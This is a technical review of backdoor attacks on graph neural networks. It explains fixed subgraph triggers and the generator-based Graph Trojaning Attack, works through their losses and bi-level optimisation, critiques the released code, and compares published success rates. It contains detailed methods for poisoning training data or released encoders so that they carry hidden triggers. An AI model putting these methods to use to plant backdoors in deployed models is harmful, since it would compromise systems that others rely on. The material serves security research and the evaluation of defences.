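# Adaptive and generator-produced triggers in backdoor attacks on graph neural networks

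## Backdoors and triggers in graph neural networks

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input. A graph consists of nodes, the edges that join them and, usually, a list of numbers for each node, called its features. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and banks use them to flag fraudulent transactions. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the network. The backdoored model classifies ordinary inputs about as well as a clean model, but when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, it outputs a target class that the attacker chose beforehand. In graphs, the trigger is usually a small subgraph, sometimes with chosen node features.

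The simplest attacks insert one fixed trigger into every input. Others compute a separate trigger for each input, called an adaptive trigger, either with a trained network (a trigger generator) or from gradients. The Graph Trojaning Attack of 2020 was the first of these on graphs. How much the newer attacks matter depends on what an adaptive trigger achieves that a fixed one does not, and on what the attacker must know to compute it.

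### Message passing, readout and the two tasks

A GNN works in rounds, or layers. In each round every node collects the current vectors of its neighbours and combines them with its own, an operation called message passing. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of the field, write one round for a node $v$ as

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} \cdot \phi\left(h_v^{(l)}, \{h_u^{(l)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

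Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after $l$ rounds, and $h_v^{(0)}$ is the node's features. $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, $\phi$ is an aggregation function such as the mean, $W^{(l)}$ holds learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function.

After $K$ rounds of message passing, a node's vector depends only on nodes up to $K$ edges away, so a trigger has to be within $K$ edges of a node to change the prediction for it. For example, suppose three nodes are connected in a row, a–b–c, with the single features 0, 0 and 6, and in each round every node averages its value with those of its neighbours, without weights or a non-linearity. After one round the values are 0, 2 and 3. Node a has not changed, because c is two edges away. After the second round a has the value 1, all of which came from c through b.

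A node's final vector is called its embedding. In node classification, the model uses each node's embedding to predict that node's class, such as whether an account is fake. Graph classification requires one vector for the whole graph, so a readout function pools all the node embeddings, for instance by summing or averaging them, and a classifier uses the pooled vector to predict the graph's class, such as whether a molecule is toxic. A trigger attached to a node in node classification directly affects the embedding used for the prediction, whereas a trigger in graph classification has to shift a pooled vector to which every other node also contributes.

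Node classification can be transductive or inductive. In the transductive setting, the model trains on a single graph in which some nodes have labels, then predicts the labels of the other nodes in that graph. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are absent from the training graph, as when a social network applies a trained model to new users. An attacker in the inductive setting needs triggers that work on nodes unseen when the attack was prepared. Usage varies. *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the Graph Trojaning Attack, uses "inductive" for graph classification and "transductive" for node classification.

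### How researchers measure a backdoor

Researchers evaluate nearly every attack in this literature with two metrics. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the backdoored model assigns to the target class. The clean accuracy drop is a clean model's accuracy on untriggered inputs minus the backdoored model's accuracy on the same inputs. An attacker wants a high ASR and a drop near zero, since a user who tests the model on clean data would notice a large drop.

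Papers calculate the ASR over different sets of inputs. Some researchers insert triggers only into test inputs whose true class is not the target class. Others insert them into every test input, so inputs that already belong to the target class count as successes. In node classification, the count may cover only the nodes to which the attacker attached a trigger or, as in Xi and colleagues' work, all unlabelled nodes within $K$ steps of the trigger. Even without a backdoor, the ASR is above zero because a clean model misclassifies some inputs into the target class. This inflates the ASR more when the target class is common, so Xi and colleagues chose the smallest class in each dataset to limit the effect.

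### A fixed trigger: the subgraph attack

Zhang, Jia and colleagues attacked graph classification in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks* (2021, first circulated in 2020). Their trigger has no features of its own and does not depend on the graph into which it is inserted.

1. Draw a random subgraph of $t$ nodes. The Erdős–Rényi model does this by joining each pair of nodes independently with a fixed probability, here 0.8.
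2. Pick a small share of the training graphs, 5% by default. In each, choose $t$ existing nodes at random, delete the edges among them and rewire them in the pattern of the subgraph.
3. Change the labels of these graphs to the target class.
4. Let the victim train a GNN on the altered dataset in the usual way. The poisoned graphs share little except the subgraph, so the model comes to associate it with the target class.
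5. At test time, rewire $t$ nodes of a new graph into the same subgraph.

The experiments used three datasets: 658 graphs, each linking a Bitcoin transaction to the transactions it exchanged money with; 1,481 graphs, each linking a Twitter user to their followers and the accounts they follow; and 5,000 scientific collaboration networks from the COLLAB benchmark. The trigger had a fifth as many nodes as the average graph in each dataset, or 3, 13 and 15 nodes respectively. On Twitter, the attacker poisoned about 50 of the 987 training graphs. The researchers also measured how often graphs from other classes received the target label when the trigger was missing from training, testing or both, which few later papers do.

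| Share of non-target graphs given the target label | Bitcoin | Twitter | COLLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger anywhere | 40% | 19% | 25% |
| Trigger in training graphs only | 45% | 28% | 37% |
| Trigger in test graphs only | 51% | 24% | 52% |
| Trigger in both (the attack) | 78% | 82% | 75% |

Clean accuracy fell by two or three percentage points, from starting values between 71% and 78%. The attack works, but the reported success rates overstate the backdoor's effect. On COLLAB, a clean model already assigns 52% of the rewired graphs to the target class, and the backdoor adds 23 points. The result on Twitter is more convincing, since the backdoor adds 58 points there.

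When Zhang and colleagues drew a new random subgraph for every Twitter graph instead of reusing one, the ASR fell only from 82% to 81%. They suspect that the random subgraphs are so alike in structure that the model treats them as one pattern. These triggers vary between graphs, but they are not adaptive because they do not depend on the graph. Placement mattered much more on Twitter. The ASR was 82% with random nodes, 68% with the best-connected nodes, 55% with the least-connected and only 28% with a set of nodes that were already densely linked, perhaps because a dense trigger changes little there. On the other two datasets, all four choices were within about five points of each other. So even a fixed trigger's success can depend heavily on its surroundings, which leaves room for a method that takes them into account.

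Erdős–Rényi random subgraphs worked better as triggers than subgraphs from two other random models whose output looks more like natural networks, probably because a graph neural network learns an unusual pattern more easily. But a defender would also search for unusual patterns, and much of the later work on adaptive triggers tries to escape this trade-off.

Zhang and colleagues tested two defences themselves. The first searches each graph for its densest part and deletes the edges there. It located the trigger in 13% of Bitcoin graphs and in 5% or fewer of the graphs in the other datasets, and the ASR stayed above 70%. The second, randomized subsampling, classifies 100 copies of a graph, each keeping a random tenth of the node pairs, and takes a majority vote. On Twitter, this lowered the ASR by 39 points and accuracy by 2 points. When the trigger was enlarged from 20% to 30% of the average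 graph, the defence lowered the ASR by less than one point.

Later papers call this attack SBA and use it as the standard fixed-trigger baseline, often on a task it was not designed for. *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to inductive node classification, where the attacker attaches up to three trigger nodes to a victim node. These trigger nodes need features, which the 2021 attack did not have to supply because it used each node's number of edges as its only feature. *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers* (2025) distinguishes SBA-Samp, which samples the features from the training graph, from SBA-Gen, which generates them. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) still includes SBA, with random features, among its attacks.

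The fixed trigger performed poorly in this form. Dai and colleagues measured an ASR for SBA-Samp of 34.9% on Cora and 30.4% on Pubmed, two small citation networks, and less than 1% on two large graphs, Flickr and OGB-arxiv. Uniform guessing among Pubmed's three classes would do as well. However, the attacker poisoned few nodes, only 160 of about 169,000 on OGB-arxiv. The fixed trigger can work on that graph with many more poisoned nodes. In a separate test there against one architecture, the ASR rose from 0.06% with 80 poisoned nodes to 34.5% with 800 and 75.5% with 2,400. Dai and colleagues also report 61.0% for 2,400 nodes, in what they describe as the same setting.

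In graph classification, by contrast, fixed triggers have worked well. In *BadImplant*, Khan, Miah and Bi (2026) planted three fixed Erdős–Rényi triggers in one model, each with its own target class, and attached each trigger to the host graph by a single new edge instead of rewiring existing nodes. Across five datasets, every trigger reached an attack success rate between 89% and 99.95%, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points. The same experiment failed on most datasets when the triggers were inserted by replacement, the older method. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits converted to graphs, replacement reduced clean accuracy from 90.6% to 18.1%. With the new method, triggers of only two or three nodes still reached a 99% success rate on one image dataset with about 118 nodes per graph. An adaptive attack on graph classification that beats the 2021 results therefore doesn't by itself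 show that adaptation was needed, because a better way of attaching a fixed trigger may improve results as much.

### What the attacker controls and knows

Attackers on GNNs start from one of two positions. In the first, the attacker changes a model's weights before release. Many users download a pre-trained encoder, the part of a GNN that turns a graph or node into an embedding. They add a small classifier for their own downstream task, then fine-tune either both parts (full tuning) or only the classifier (partial tuning). In the threat model of Xi and colleagues, the attacker takes such an encoder, alters its weights but not its architecture, which a user could check against the specification, and publishes the result. In the more recent *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (2025), the attacker runs the whole pre-training and releases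 the model as open source.

In the second position, the attacker changes only the training data, and the victim trains the model. Zhang and colleagues give the example of training graphs collected from the public, some of whom work for the attacker. Dai and colleagues imagine fake accounts that link to real users, and false reports that produce the wrong labels. This attacker has less power because the victim picks the model and the training procedure.

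The attacker must also get the trigger into an input once the model is in use. To do this by rewiring the connections among existing users, the attacker must control those users, which isn't necessary when adding new accounts.

Yang and colleagues sort attackers into white-box (full access to the model), black-box (no access to its internals) and grey-box (something in between). Those labels are too coarse for comparing adaptive attacks: the attacker of Xi and colleagues holds every weight of the encoder and knows nothing about the classifier that will sit on top of it. Five kinds of knowledge are better kept apart:

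- Training data. Dai and colleagues let the attacker read the training graph and poison a limited number of nodes. Xi and colleagues give the attacker a sample from the downstream task, and found that 1% of its data was often enough.
- Architecture. An attacker who alters a released model has it in hand. One who alters only data usually does not know it, and may train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim's, to design triggers against.
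- Weights. The first kind of attacker sets them, at least until the user fine-tunes; the second never sees them.
- The downstream classifier. This matters only when somebody reuses a pre-trained encoder. An attacker who does not know the classifier cannot optimise a trigger against its final predictions and has to work on the embeddings.
- The fine-tuning method. Full tuning changes the very weights in which the attacker hid the backdoor, and partial tuning leaves them alone.

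The same attack can be studied under more than one of these assumptions. Xi and colleagues designed the Graph Trojaning Attack for an attacker who alters weights, but Dai and colleagues ran it as a data-poisoning attack in their comparisons, and Yang and colleagues describe it as one. Two published success rates for the attack may therefore be for attackers with quite different powers.

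## The Graph Trojaning Attack: how a network produces a trigger for each graph

The Graph Trojaning Attack, or GTA, replaces the fixed subgraph with the output of a second neural network, the trigger generator. Xi and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2021. The attacker publishes the altered encoder and keeps the generator. To attack a graph later, the attacker runs the generator on that graph and gets a subgraph made for it.

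### Two aims, both stated on embeddings

Let $f_\theta$ be the encoder with weights $\theta$, let $\theta_0$ be its original weights, and let $h$ be the classifier that some user will put on top. Write $m(G; g_t)$ for the graph that results when the attacker places the trigger $g_t$ in the graph $G$. With $y_t$ as the target class, the attacker wants

$$h(f_\theta(m(G; g_t))) = y_t \quad\text{and}\quad h(f_\theta(G)) = h(f_{\theta_0}(G))$$

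The left-hand condition sends triggered graphs to the target class. The right-hand one keeps the predictions for clean graphs as they were.

Since $h$ is unknown, the attacker works on the embedding, which is all that $h$ receives. If a triggered graph has the same embedding as a real graph of the target class, every possible classifier gives the two graphs the same label. And if a clean graph keeps its old embedding, every classifier treats it as it would have with the original encoder. So Xi and colleagues define both losses on embeddings:

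$$\ell_{atk} = \mathbb{E}_{G \in D[\setminus y_t],\; G' \in D[y_t]}\; \Delta\big(f_\theta(m(G; g_t)),\, f_\theta(G')\big)$$

$$\ell_{ret} = \mathbb{E}_{G \in D}\; \Delta\big(f_\theta(G),\, f_{\theta_0}(G)\big)$$

$D$ is the attacker's sample of data from the downstream task. $D[y_t]$ contains its target-class graphs, and $D[\setminus y_t]$ contains the rest. $\Delta$ measures the distance between two embeddings. The attack loss $\ell_{atk}$ is low when the embeddings of triggered graphs are close to those of real target-class graphs, and the retention loss $\ell_{ret}$ is low when the embeddings of clean graphs change little.

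Suppose the target class has two graphs, with embeddings (4, 0) and (6, 0), and $\Delta$ is the squared distance. A triggered graph embedded at (5, 0) has an average loss of 1, while one at (4, 0) has an average loss of 2. Minimizing the attack loss therefore moves the embeddings of triggered graphs towards the middle of the target class, where an unknown classifier is most likely to assign the target label.

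The attacker therefore needs labelled examples from the downstream task to tell where the target class lies in the embedding space. The match between embeddings is never exact, and a user who fine-tunes the encoder changes the embeddings again. The argument makes it plausible that the backdoor still works with a classifier the attacker doesn't know, but only experiments can establish that it does. Xi and colleagues tested the attack with three quite different types of classifier, and its success rate was between 90.1% and 99.5%.

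### From node encodings to a subgraph

The generator works on a region of the host graph, a set of nodes that the trigger will replace. It first computes an encoding $z_i$ for each node $i$ in the region using a graph attention network, a GNN in which learned scores determine how much each neighbour contributes to a node's vector. Since the network processes the host graph, $z_i$ depends on both the node's own features and its surroundings. Two regions with the same internal shape but different neighbours get different encodings, so the generator can give them different triggers.

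The generator then decides, for every pair of nodes in the region, whether the trigger has an edge between them. It multiplies both encodings by a learned matrix $W_c$ and compares the directions of the results:

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \frac{(W_c z_i)\cdot(W_c z_j)}{\lVert W_c z_i\rVert\,\lVert W_c z_j\rVert} \ge 0.5, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A threshold of 0.5 means that two nodes get an edge when the angle between their projected encodings is at most 60 degrees. A learned layer produces the new features of each node:

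$$\tilde{X}_i = \sigma(W_f z_i + b_f)$$

Here $W_f$ and $b_f$ are learned and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. The letter $\omega$ stands for all the generator's weights together.

Suppose a region has three nodes, A, B and C, with encodings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and $W_c$ is the identity matrix, so it leaves the encodings unchanged. Each encoding has length 1, so the cosine similarity is the dot product: 0.8 for A and B, 0.6 for B and C, and 0 for A and C. The generator draws the edges A–B and B–C, and the trigger is a path. In another graph, A and B have the same encodings but C has (0.96, 0.28). The similarities are now 0.8, 0.936 and 0.96, so all three pairs pass the threshold, and the same weights produce a triangle.

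Training changes which nodes are similar enough to be joined by an edge. Suppose $W_c$ halves the second coordinate instead of leaving it unchanged. In the first graph, B becomes (0.8, 0.3) and C becomes (0, 0.5), and their similarity falls from 0.6 to about 0.35. The edge B–C disappears, so the path shrinks to a single edge and C is unconnected to the other trigger nodes.

The generator's triggers do not have to differ between graphs. If $W_f$ is zero, every node in every graph receives the same features, $\sigma(b_f)$. If $W_c$ maps all the encodings to positive multiples of a single vector, all the similarities equal 1 and every trigger is fully connected. A shared trigger is thus a special case of the generator's output, and training could converge to it if adaptation brought no benefit. Xi and colleagues found that GTA had a higher success rate than shared triggers in every setting they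 compared.

The edge rule's threshold makes training difficult. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss, but with a threshold most small changes have no effect. If the similarity of two nodes rises from 0.3 to 0.4, there is still no edge, so the graph and the loss stay the same. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. A common solution is the straight-through estimator, which applies the threshold when computing the graph but ignores it when computing gradients. The resulting gradient is not exact, but it usually points in a useful direction.

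### Where the trigger goes

Given a trigger, the mixing function $m$ finds the most similar subgraph of the same size in the host graph and replaces it with the trigger. If the trigger is a three-node path and the host graph already contains one, the replacement changes only node features, not edges. A close match keeps the change small, so a defender is less likely to notice it.

The generator can produce a trigger only after the nodes to replace have been chosen, but the mixing function chooses those nodes by comparing them with a trigger. Xi and colleagues therefore alternate between the two steps. They begin with a random region in each graph, generate a trigger for it, look for the best place to put that trigger, and use that place as the region in the next round.

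In the example above, the generator first produces a path for A, B and C. If three other nodes in the graph, D, E and F, already form a path, the mixing function moves the trigger there. The generator then encodes D, E and F. If their encodings resemble the second set in the example, the generator produces a triangle, and the search starts again for that shape. The method does not guarantee that this process settles on one location.

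The search also takes a lot of computation. A graph of 100 nodes contains about 75 million different sets of five nodes, and each set can line up with a five-node trigger in 120 ways. An algorithm can discard most of these early, but it has to repeat the search for every graph whenever the triggers change. According to the README of *GraphBackdoor*, the code that Xi and colleagues released, the code drops the search and keeps the trigger in a fixed region because of this computation.

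An attacker using GTA has to repeat encoding, generation and placement for each graph attacked after release, none of which a fixed trigger requires. The attacker has to read the graph around the trigger at the time of the attack, and so cannot prepare a subgraph in advance for somebody else to insert.

### Bi-level optimisation and the look-ahead gradient

The generator's weights and the encoder's weights depend on each other as well. A good trigger is one that works on the encoder after the attacker has altered it, and how the attacker should alter the encoder depends on the triggers. Xi and colleagues write this as a bi-level optimisation, a problem that contains another problem inside it:

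$$\omega^* = \arg\min_\omega\; \ell_{atk}(\theta^*(\omega), \omega) \quad \text{(upper problem)}$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_\theta\; \ell_{ret}(\theta, \omega) \quad \text{(lower problem)}$$

The lower problem is to find the best encoder for a given generator. The upper problem is to find the generator whose best encoder gives the lowest attack loss. To solve this exactly, the attacker would have to train an encoder from start to finish for every small change to the generator.

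Alternating small updates to the encoder and the generator, with the other held fixed each time, is a shortcut that can miss the generator's effect on the trained encoder. In a toy problem, let the model be a single number $\theta$ and the trigger a single number $\omega$. Training the model minimises $\tfrac12(\theta-\omega)^2$, so a fully trained model ends at $\theta = \omega$. The attacker wants the model to end at 3 and minimises $\tfrac12(\theta-3)^2$. Both numbers start at 0. With the model fixed, the attacker's loss does not depend on $\omega$, so its gradient with respect to $\omega$ is zero and $\omega$ stays at 0.

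Now suppose the attacker calculates where the model would be after one more training step of size 0.1, which is $\theta' = \theta - 0.1(\theta - \omega) = 0.9\,\theta + 0.1\,\omega$. This expression contains $\omega$, and the derivative of $\tfrac12(\theta'-3)^2$ with respect to $\omega$ is $0.1 \times (0-3) = -0.3$ at the start. Gradient descent therefore raises $\omega$, and the model follows it towards 3. This derivative is a look-ahead gradient, computed by differentiating through one imagined training step instead of the whole training run.

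For GTA, the imagined encoder is $\theta' = \theta - \xi\,\nabla_\theta \ell_{ret}(\theta, \omega)$, where $\xi$ is the size of the step. The chain rule splits the gradient of $\ell_{atk}(\theta', \omega)$ with respect to $\omega$ into two parts:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{atk}}{\partial \omega}(\theta', \omega)\; -\; \xi\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell_{ret}}{\partial\omega\,\partial\theta}(\theta, \omega)\;\frac{\partial \ell_{atk}}{\partial \theta'}(\theta', \omega)$$

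The part before the minus sign is the direct effect, in which a different trigger changes the graph's embedding even if the encoder stays the same. The part after it is the indirect effect, in which a different trigger changes how the encoder trains, and the changed encoder gives a different embedding. The toy problem had only the indirect effect.

The full training loop is then:

1. Choose a random region in every training graph outside the target class.
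2. Move the encoder's weights one gradient step down the retention loss, with the generator fixed.
3. Move the generator's weights one step down the attack loss, using the look-ahead gradient.
4. Generate a new trigger for each graph and let the mixing function choose its new region.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the losses stop falling.

The encoder in this loop takes only one training step each time the triggers change, so it never finishes training against any of them. Over many rounds it can drift far from the encoder that full training would give. Xi and colleagues therefore periodically train the encoder thoroughly against the current triggers, then continue the loop with the retrained encoder.

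### A retention loss without a trigger

This procedure would not implant a backdoor if followed exactly as printed. The retention loss compares the new and old embeddings of clean graphs, and although Xi and colleagues write it as $\ell_{ret}(\theta, \omega)$, its formula for graph classification contains no trigger. The original encoder already gives this loss its minimum value of zero, so step 2, starting from $\theta_0$, leaves the weights unchanged. The indirect part of the look-ahead gradient also disappears, because the loss does not depend on $\omega$.

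This leaves a generator that learns to fool an unaltered encoder, which security researchers call an evasion attack. Such an attack might succeed often, because an optimised subgraph with freely chosen features can push many graphs across a decision boundary. A high attack success rate therefore does not prove that the encoder contains a backdoor. Testing the triggers on a clean model, as Zhang and colleagues did for the fixed trigger, distinguishes a backdoor from an evasion attack.

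Adding triggered graphs to $D$ would not fix the formula, because the retention loss would then train the encoder to give those graphs the same embeddings they had under the original weights, which is the opposite of what a backdoor does. The encoder needs a training signal that ties triggered graphs to the target class.

Xi and colleagues' slides for the conference talk indicate that they intended such a signal. They describe inserting triggers into graphs from outside the target class and training the GNN on the resulting poisoned set, and they gloss the retention loss simply as the loss of the GNN. The code in *GraphBackdoor* is more explicit. It changes the labels of the triggered graphs to the target class and trains the model on

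$$\ell_{model} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{G \in P} \mathrm{CE}\big(m(G; g_t),\, y_t\big) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{G \in N} \mathrm{CE}\big(G,\, y_G\big)$$

where $P$ is the set of triggered graphs, $N$ the set of clean ones, $y_G$ the true label of $G$, and CE the cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, applied to the model's prediction. The sum over $P$ implants the backdoor and the sum over $N$ preserves ordinary accuracy. By default $\lambda$ is 1, which gives the two equal weight.

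Later descriptions of the attack fit this reading. Yang and colleagues treat GTA as data poisoning and write that the model and the generator train together. In their table of attacker capabilities, the GTA attacker controls the training samples and the loss function but not the model. *Transferable Graph Backdoor Attack* (2022) also describes GTA's triggers as a way to poison graphs. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (2024) mentions only the generator and its sample-specific triggers, so it does not help decide the question.

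The most plausible explanation is that the printed formula omits a term and the encoder in practice trains on triggered graphs too. The code does not confirm this for the embedding version of the attack, because it uses class labels throughout. The natural fix for that version is to train the encoder to reduce the attack loss as well as the retention loss.

This repair also changes the meaning of "bi-level". With its default settings, the code alternates between training the model and training the generator, using practically the same loss for both, whereas a true bi-level problem has a different loss at each level. When the losses are the same, looking ahead has little effect, because the indirect part of the gradient is multiplied by $\partial \ell_{atk}/\partial\theta'$, which is zero by definition for a fully trained model. The code omits the look-ahead step, which probably does little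 harm because it trains the model for 40 passes over the data between generator updates.

### How the released code differs from the published method

Xi and colleagues call the release a lightweight implementation. The README lists several simplifications, and the code contains others that the README does not mention.

| Part of the attack | Published method | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the host graph | Encodings from an attention network | Connections up to two edges away, and summed features of the nodes there |
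| Edges of the trigger | Cosine similarity of at least 0.5 | A three-layer network with a threshold of 0.5 |
| Features of the trigger | One learned layer | A separate three-layer network |
| Location | Most similar subgraph, updated each round | Random nodes, which stay the same |
| Losses | Distances between embeddings | Classification loss on labels |
| Gradient for the generator | One-step look-ahead | Current model only |
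| Node classification | Included | Left out |

The default trigger has five nodes and goes into 10% of the training graphs. Before the generator runs, the code deletes all edges among the five nodes and sets their features to zero, so the generator adapts the trigger to the region's surroundings, not its original contents. The program then runs three rounds of four alternations each. It is supposed to draw new graphs for every round, but it resets the random seed to the same value each time and so picks the same graphs and nodes.

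According to the README, optimising on labels instead of embeddings was about as effective and much simpler to implement. But it requires a classifier, and the code trains and attacks the encoder and classifier as one model. The switch matters most for the attack's original purpose, because running the code doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive under someone else's classifier.

The code also has a fault that prevents the generator's network for producing edges from learning. The code correctly uses a straight-through estimator for the edge threshold, but it then detaches the trigger's edges from the gradient calculation and converts them into a plain array before the default GNN processes them. No gradient reaches the network that produces the edges, so it keeps its random starting weights. The edges still vary from graph to graph because the network receives different inputs, but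 the attack's success has no influence on them. The node features don't go through this conversion, so the network that produces them can learn. The attention-based GNN in the release has the same fault.

This fault may not affect the published results, because Xi and colleagues rebuilt the GNNs with a different software library for the release. But the README recommends the code to researchers who want to compare GTA with their own attacks, and anyone who used it without fixing the fault tested a version that learns features but not edges. A new attack that beats this version does not necessarily beat the published method.

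The code's main success rate covers all triggered test graphs, including those that belonged to the target class from the start, which favours the attack. The code also calculates a separate "flip rate" for graphs from other classes, and this is the fairer measure. The program ends the round once the main rate on the test graphs reaches 100%. This also favours the attack, because the test data partly determine when training stops.

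### Node classification

In node classification, there is only one graph, and the attacker replaces one of its subgraphs. The attacker wants the model to assign the target class to every unlabelled node within $K$ edges of the replaced subgraph, where $K$ is the number of layers in the GNN. Nodes farther away, which the trigger cannot influence, should keep their correct predictions.

Xi and colleagues assume here that the attacker has both the graph and the classifier. With the classifier known, there is no need to work through embeddings, and both losses use predictions:

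$$\ell_{atk} = \mathbb{E}_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{v \in N_K(g)}\; \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(v; G \oplus g_t),\, y_t\big)$$

$$\ell_{ret} = \mathbb{E}_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{v \in V_L \setminus N_K(g)}\; \mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(v; G \oplus g_t),\, y_v\big)$$

In these formulas, $g$ is the subgraph that the attacker replaces, $N_K(g)$ is the set of nodes within $K$ edges of it, $V_L$ is the set of labelled nodes, $y_v$ is the true label of node $v$, and $G \oplus g_t$ is the graph after the replacement. The function $f_\theta$ now includes the classifier and returns a prediction for one node.

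The trigger appears in this retention loss but doesn't affect its value, because the loss covers only nodes more than $K$ edges from the trigger, and the trigger can't change a $K$-layer GNN's predictions for those nodes. The lower problem therefore again amounts to ordinary training, which doesn't create the backdoor. Yang and colleagues describe training the GNN to minimise both losses at once, which trains the backdoor into it, as the code does for graph classification.

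In this version, the generator has to find one trigger subgraph that works on many nodes. If each of five trigger nodes has ten neighbours outside the trigger, and each of those has nine further neighbours, a two-layer GNN carries the trigger's influence to as many as 500 nodes. The influence reaches nodes two edges away only after being averaged with the features of many unrelated nodes. In graph classification, each trigger has to change only one prediction. This difference may partly explain why Xi and colleagues measured a success rate of only 69.1% on a Facebook graph of 12,500 nodes and 89.7% on a Bitcoin graph, compared with at least 96% in their main graph-classification tests.

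The abstract lists two advantages of the attack: the attacker does not need to know the downstream model, and the attack extends to node classification. These advantages do not hold together, because the version that Xi and colleagues specify for nodes assumes that the attacker knows the downstream model. The release does not include the code for this version. The file, apparently named transGTA.py, appears only in a list of files to exclude from publication.

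## Fixed, optimised and input-specific triggers compared

Unlike a random subgraph, GTA's triggers are optimised by gradient descent and change from one graph to the next. Measuring the effect of the second property requires a trigger that is optimised but shared by all inputs. Xi and colleagues built two such triggers for their 2021 evaluation.

BL-I is a complete subgraph, in which every pair of nodes has an edge. The attacker optimises a single feature vector that all the trigger's nodes share. In BL-II, the attacker optimises the edges and a separate feature vector for each node. GTA produces edges and features for each input. Xi and colleagues used the same settings for all three attacks within each experiment. By default, the trigger had three nodes in graph classification and six in node classification.

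Comparing BL-I with BL-II measures the gain from optimising more of the trigger, and comparing BL-II with GTA measures the gain from adapting the trigger to each input.

### What optimisation and adaptation each add

WinMal contains 1,361 graphs of Windows programs, each showing which functions call which, and the model has to recognise malware. These graphs have about 606 nodes on average. AIDS (2,000 graphs) and Toxicant (10,315) contain molecules of fewer than 20 atoms on average. Bitcoin is a single graph of 5,664 transactions, and Facebook is a single graph of 12,539 pages.

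In the table, "AIDS to Toxicant" means that the encoder was trained on AIDS and then reused on Toxicant. "ChEMBL" means an off-the-shelf encoder pre-trained on 456,000 molecules. The attacker had access to 1% of the data in the graph-classification tasks, and to the whole graph and the classifier in the two node-classification tasks.

| Task | BL-I | BL-II | GTA | Gain from optimisation | Gain from adaptation |
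|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinMal | 87.2% | 94.4% | 100% | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Toxicant to AIDS | 89.4% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| AIDS to Toxicant | 80.2% | 85.5% | 99.8% | 5.3 | 14.3 |
| ChEMBL to AIDS | 92.0% | 97.5% | 99.0% | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| ChEMBL to Toxicant | 83.5% | 86.0% | 96.4% | 2.5 | 10.4 |
| Bitcoin (nodes) | 52.1% | 68.6% | 89.7% | 16.5 | 21.1 |
| Facebook (nodes) | 42.6% | 59.6% | 69.1% | 17.0 | 9.5 |

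Averaged over the seven tasks, optimisation adds 8.6 points and adaptation adds 9.3, but the gains vary widely between tasks. Adaptation adds more than ten points on Toxicant and Bitcoin but very little on AIDS, where BL-II already succeeds on more than 95% of graphs. Only about 300 AIDS test graphs contained triggers, so a gain of 1.5 points amounts to four or five graphs, and the published tables have no error bars. The Toxicant result is much firmer because ten points there correspond to roughly 150 graphs.

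The table also understates the total effect of optimisation, because BL-I already has optimised features and its success rate is therefore not that of a random trigger.

Adaptation can help less when the attacker has more data. With the ChEMBL encoder on Toxicant, GTA's lead over BL-II fell from 13.7 points when the attacker had 0.2% of the data to 10.4 points at 1% and 5.1 points at 5%. On AIDS, both attacks reached 100% at 5%, so adaptation gave no advantage there. However, GTA still led by 13.9 points at 5% when the encoder was trained on AIDS and reused on Toxicant.

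GTA's lead over BL-II also depends on the downstream classifier. The ChEMBL-to-Toxicant result in the table comes from a small neural classifier, with which GTA leads by 10.4 points. When Xi and colleagues replaced that classifier, the lead fell to 7.1 points with naïve Bayes, 4.7 with gradient boosting and 2.1 with a random forest.

Part of the input-specific triggers' lead may come from evasion rather than the backdoor, because a trigger generated for each graph can fool an unaltered model more easily than a shared trigger can. Xi and colleagues do not report testing the three kinds of trigger on a clean encoder.

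Adaptation had little effect on how conspicuous the attack was. On the AIDS-to-Toxicant task, the triggers changed the graphs' algebraic connectivity, a measure of how well connected a graph is, by 5.6% with BL-I, 1.2% with BL-II and 1.1% with GTA. Optimising the edges therefore accounted for nearly all of the reduction. On the same task, GTA lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points while BL-II did not lower it, but this difference disappeared when the attacker had 5% of the data. Xi and colleagues suggest that a more flexible attack needs more data to preserve clean accuracy.

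### Comparisons with a random trigger

Later papers, such as *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, usually compare GTA with SBA, whose triggers have random edges and features. GTA's lead over SBA therefore combines the effects of optimisation and adaptation.

GTA can outperform SBA by a wide margin. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both attacks on node classification without a defence. The success rates for SBA and GTA were 52% and 100% on Cora, 12% and 99.7% on CiteSeer, another citation network, and 0% and 100% on Flickr. Each attack kept its original parameters, so the two differed in setup as well as in trigger type. The comparison also lacks an optimised shared trigger like BL-II, so it is unclear how much of these gaps is due to adaptation.

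In graph classification, GTA can have almost no advantage over a fixed trigger. *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared GTA with the fixed subgraph of Zhang and colleagues on three datasets (AIDS, proteins and fingerprints) and three GNN architectures. The attacker could access 1% of the data. Averaged over the nine combinations, GTA succeeded on 98.9% of triggered graphs and the fixed subgraph on 97.6%. The test sets contained only 56 to 100 triggered graphs, so the largest gap between the attacks was three graphs.

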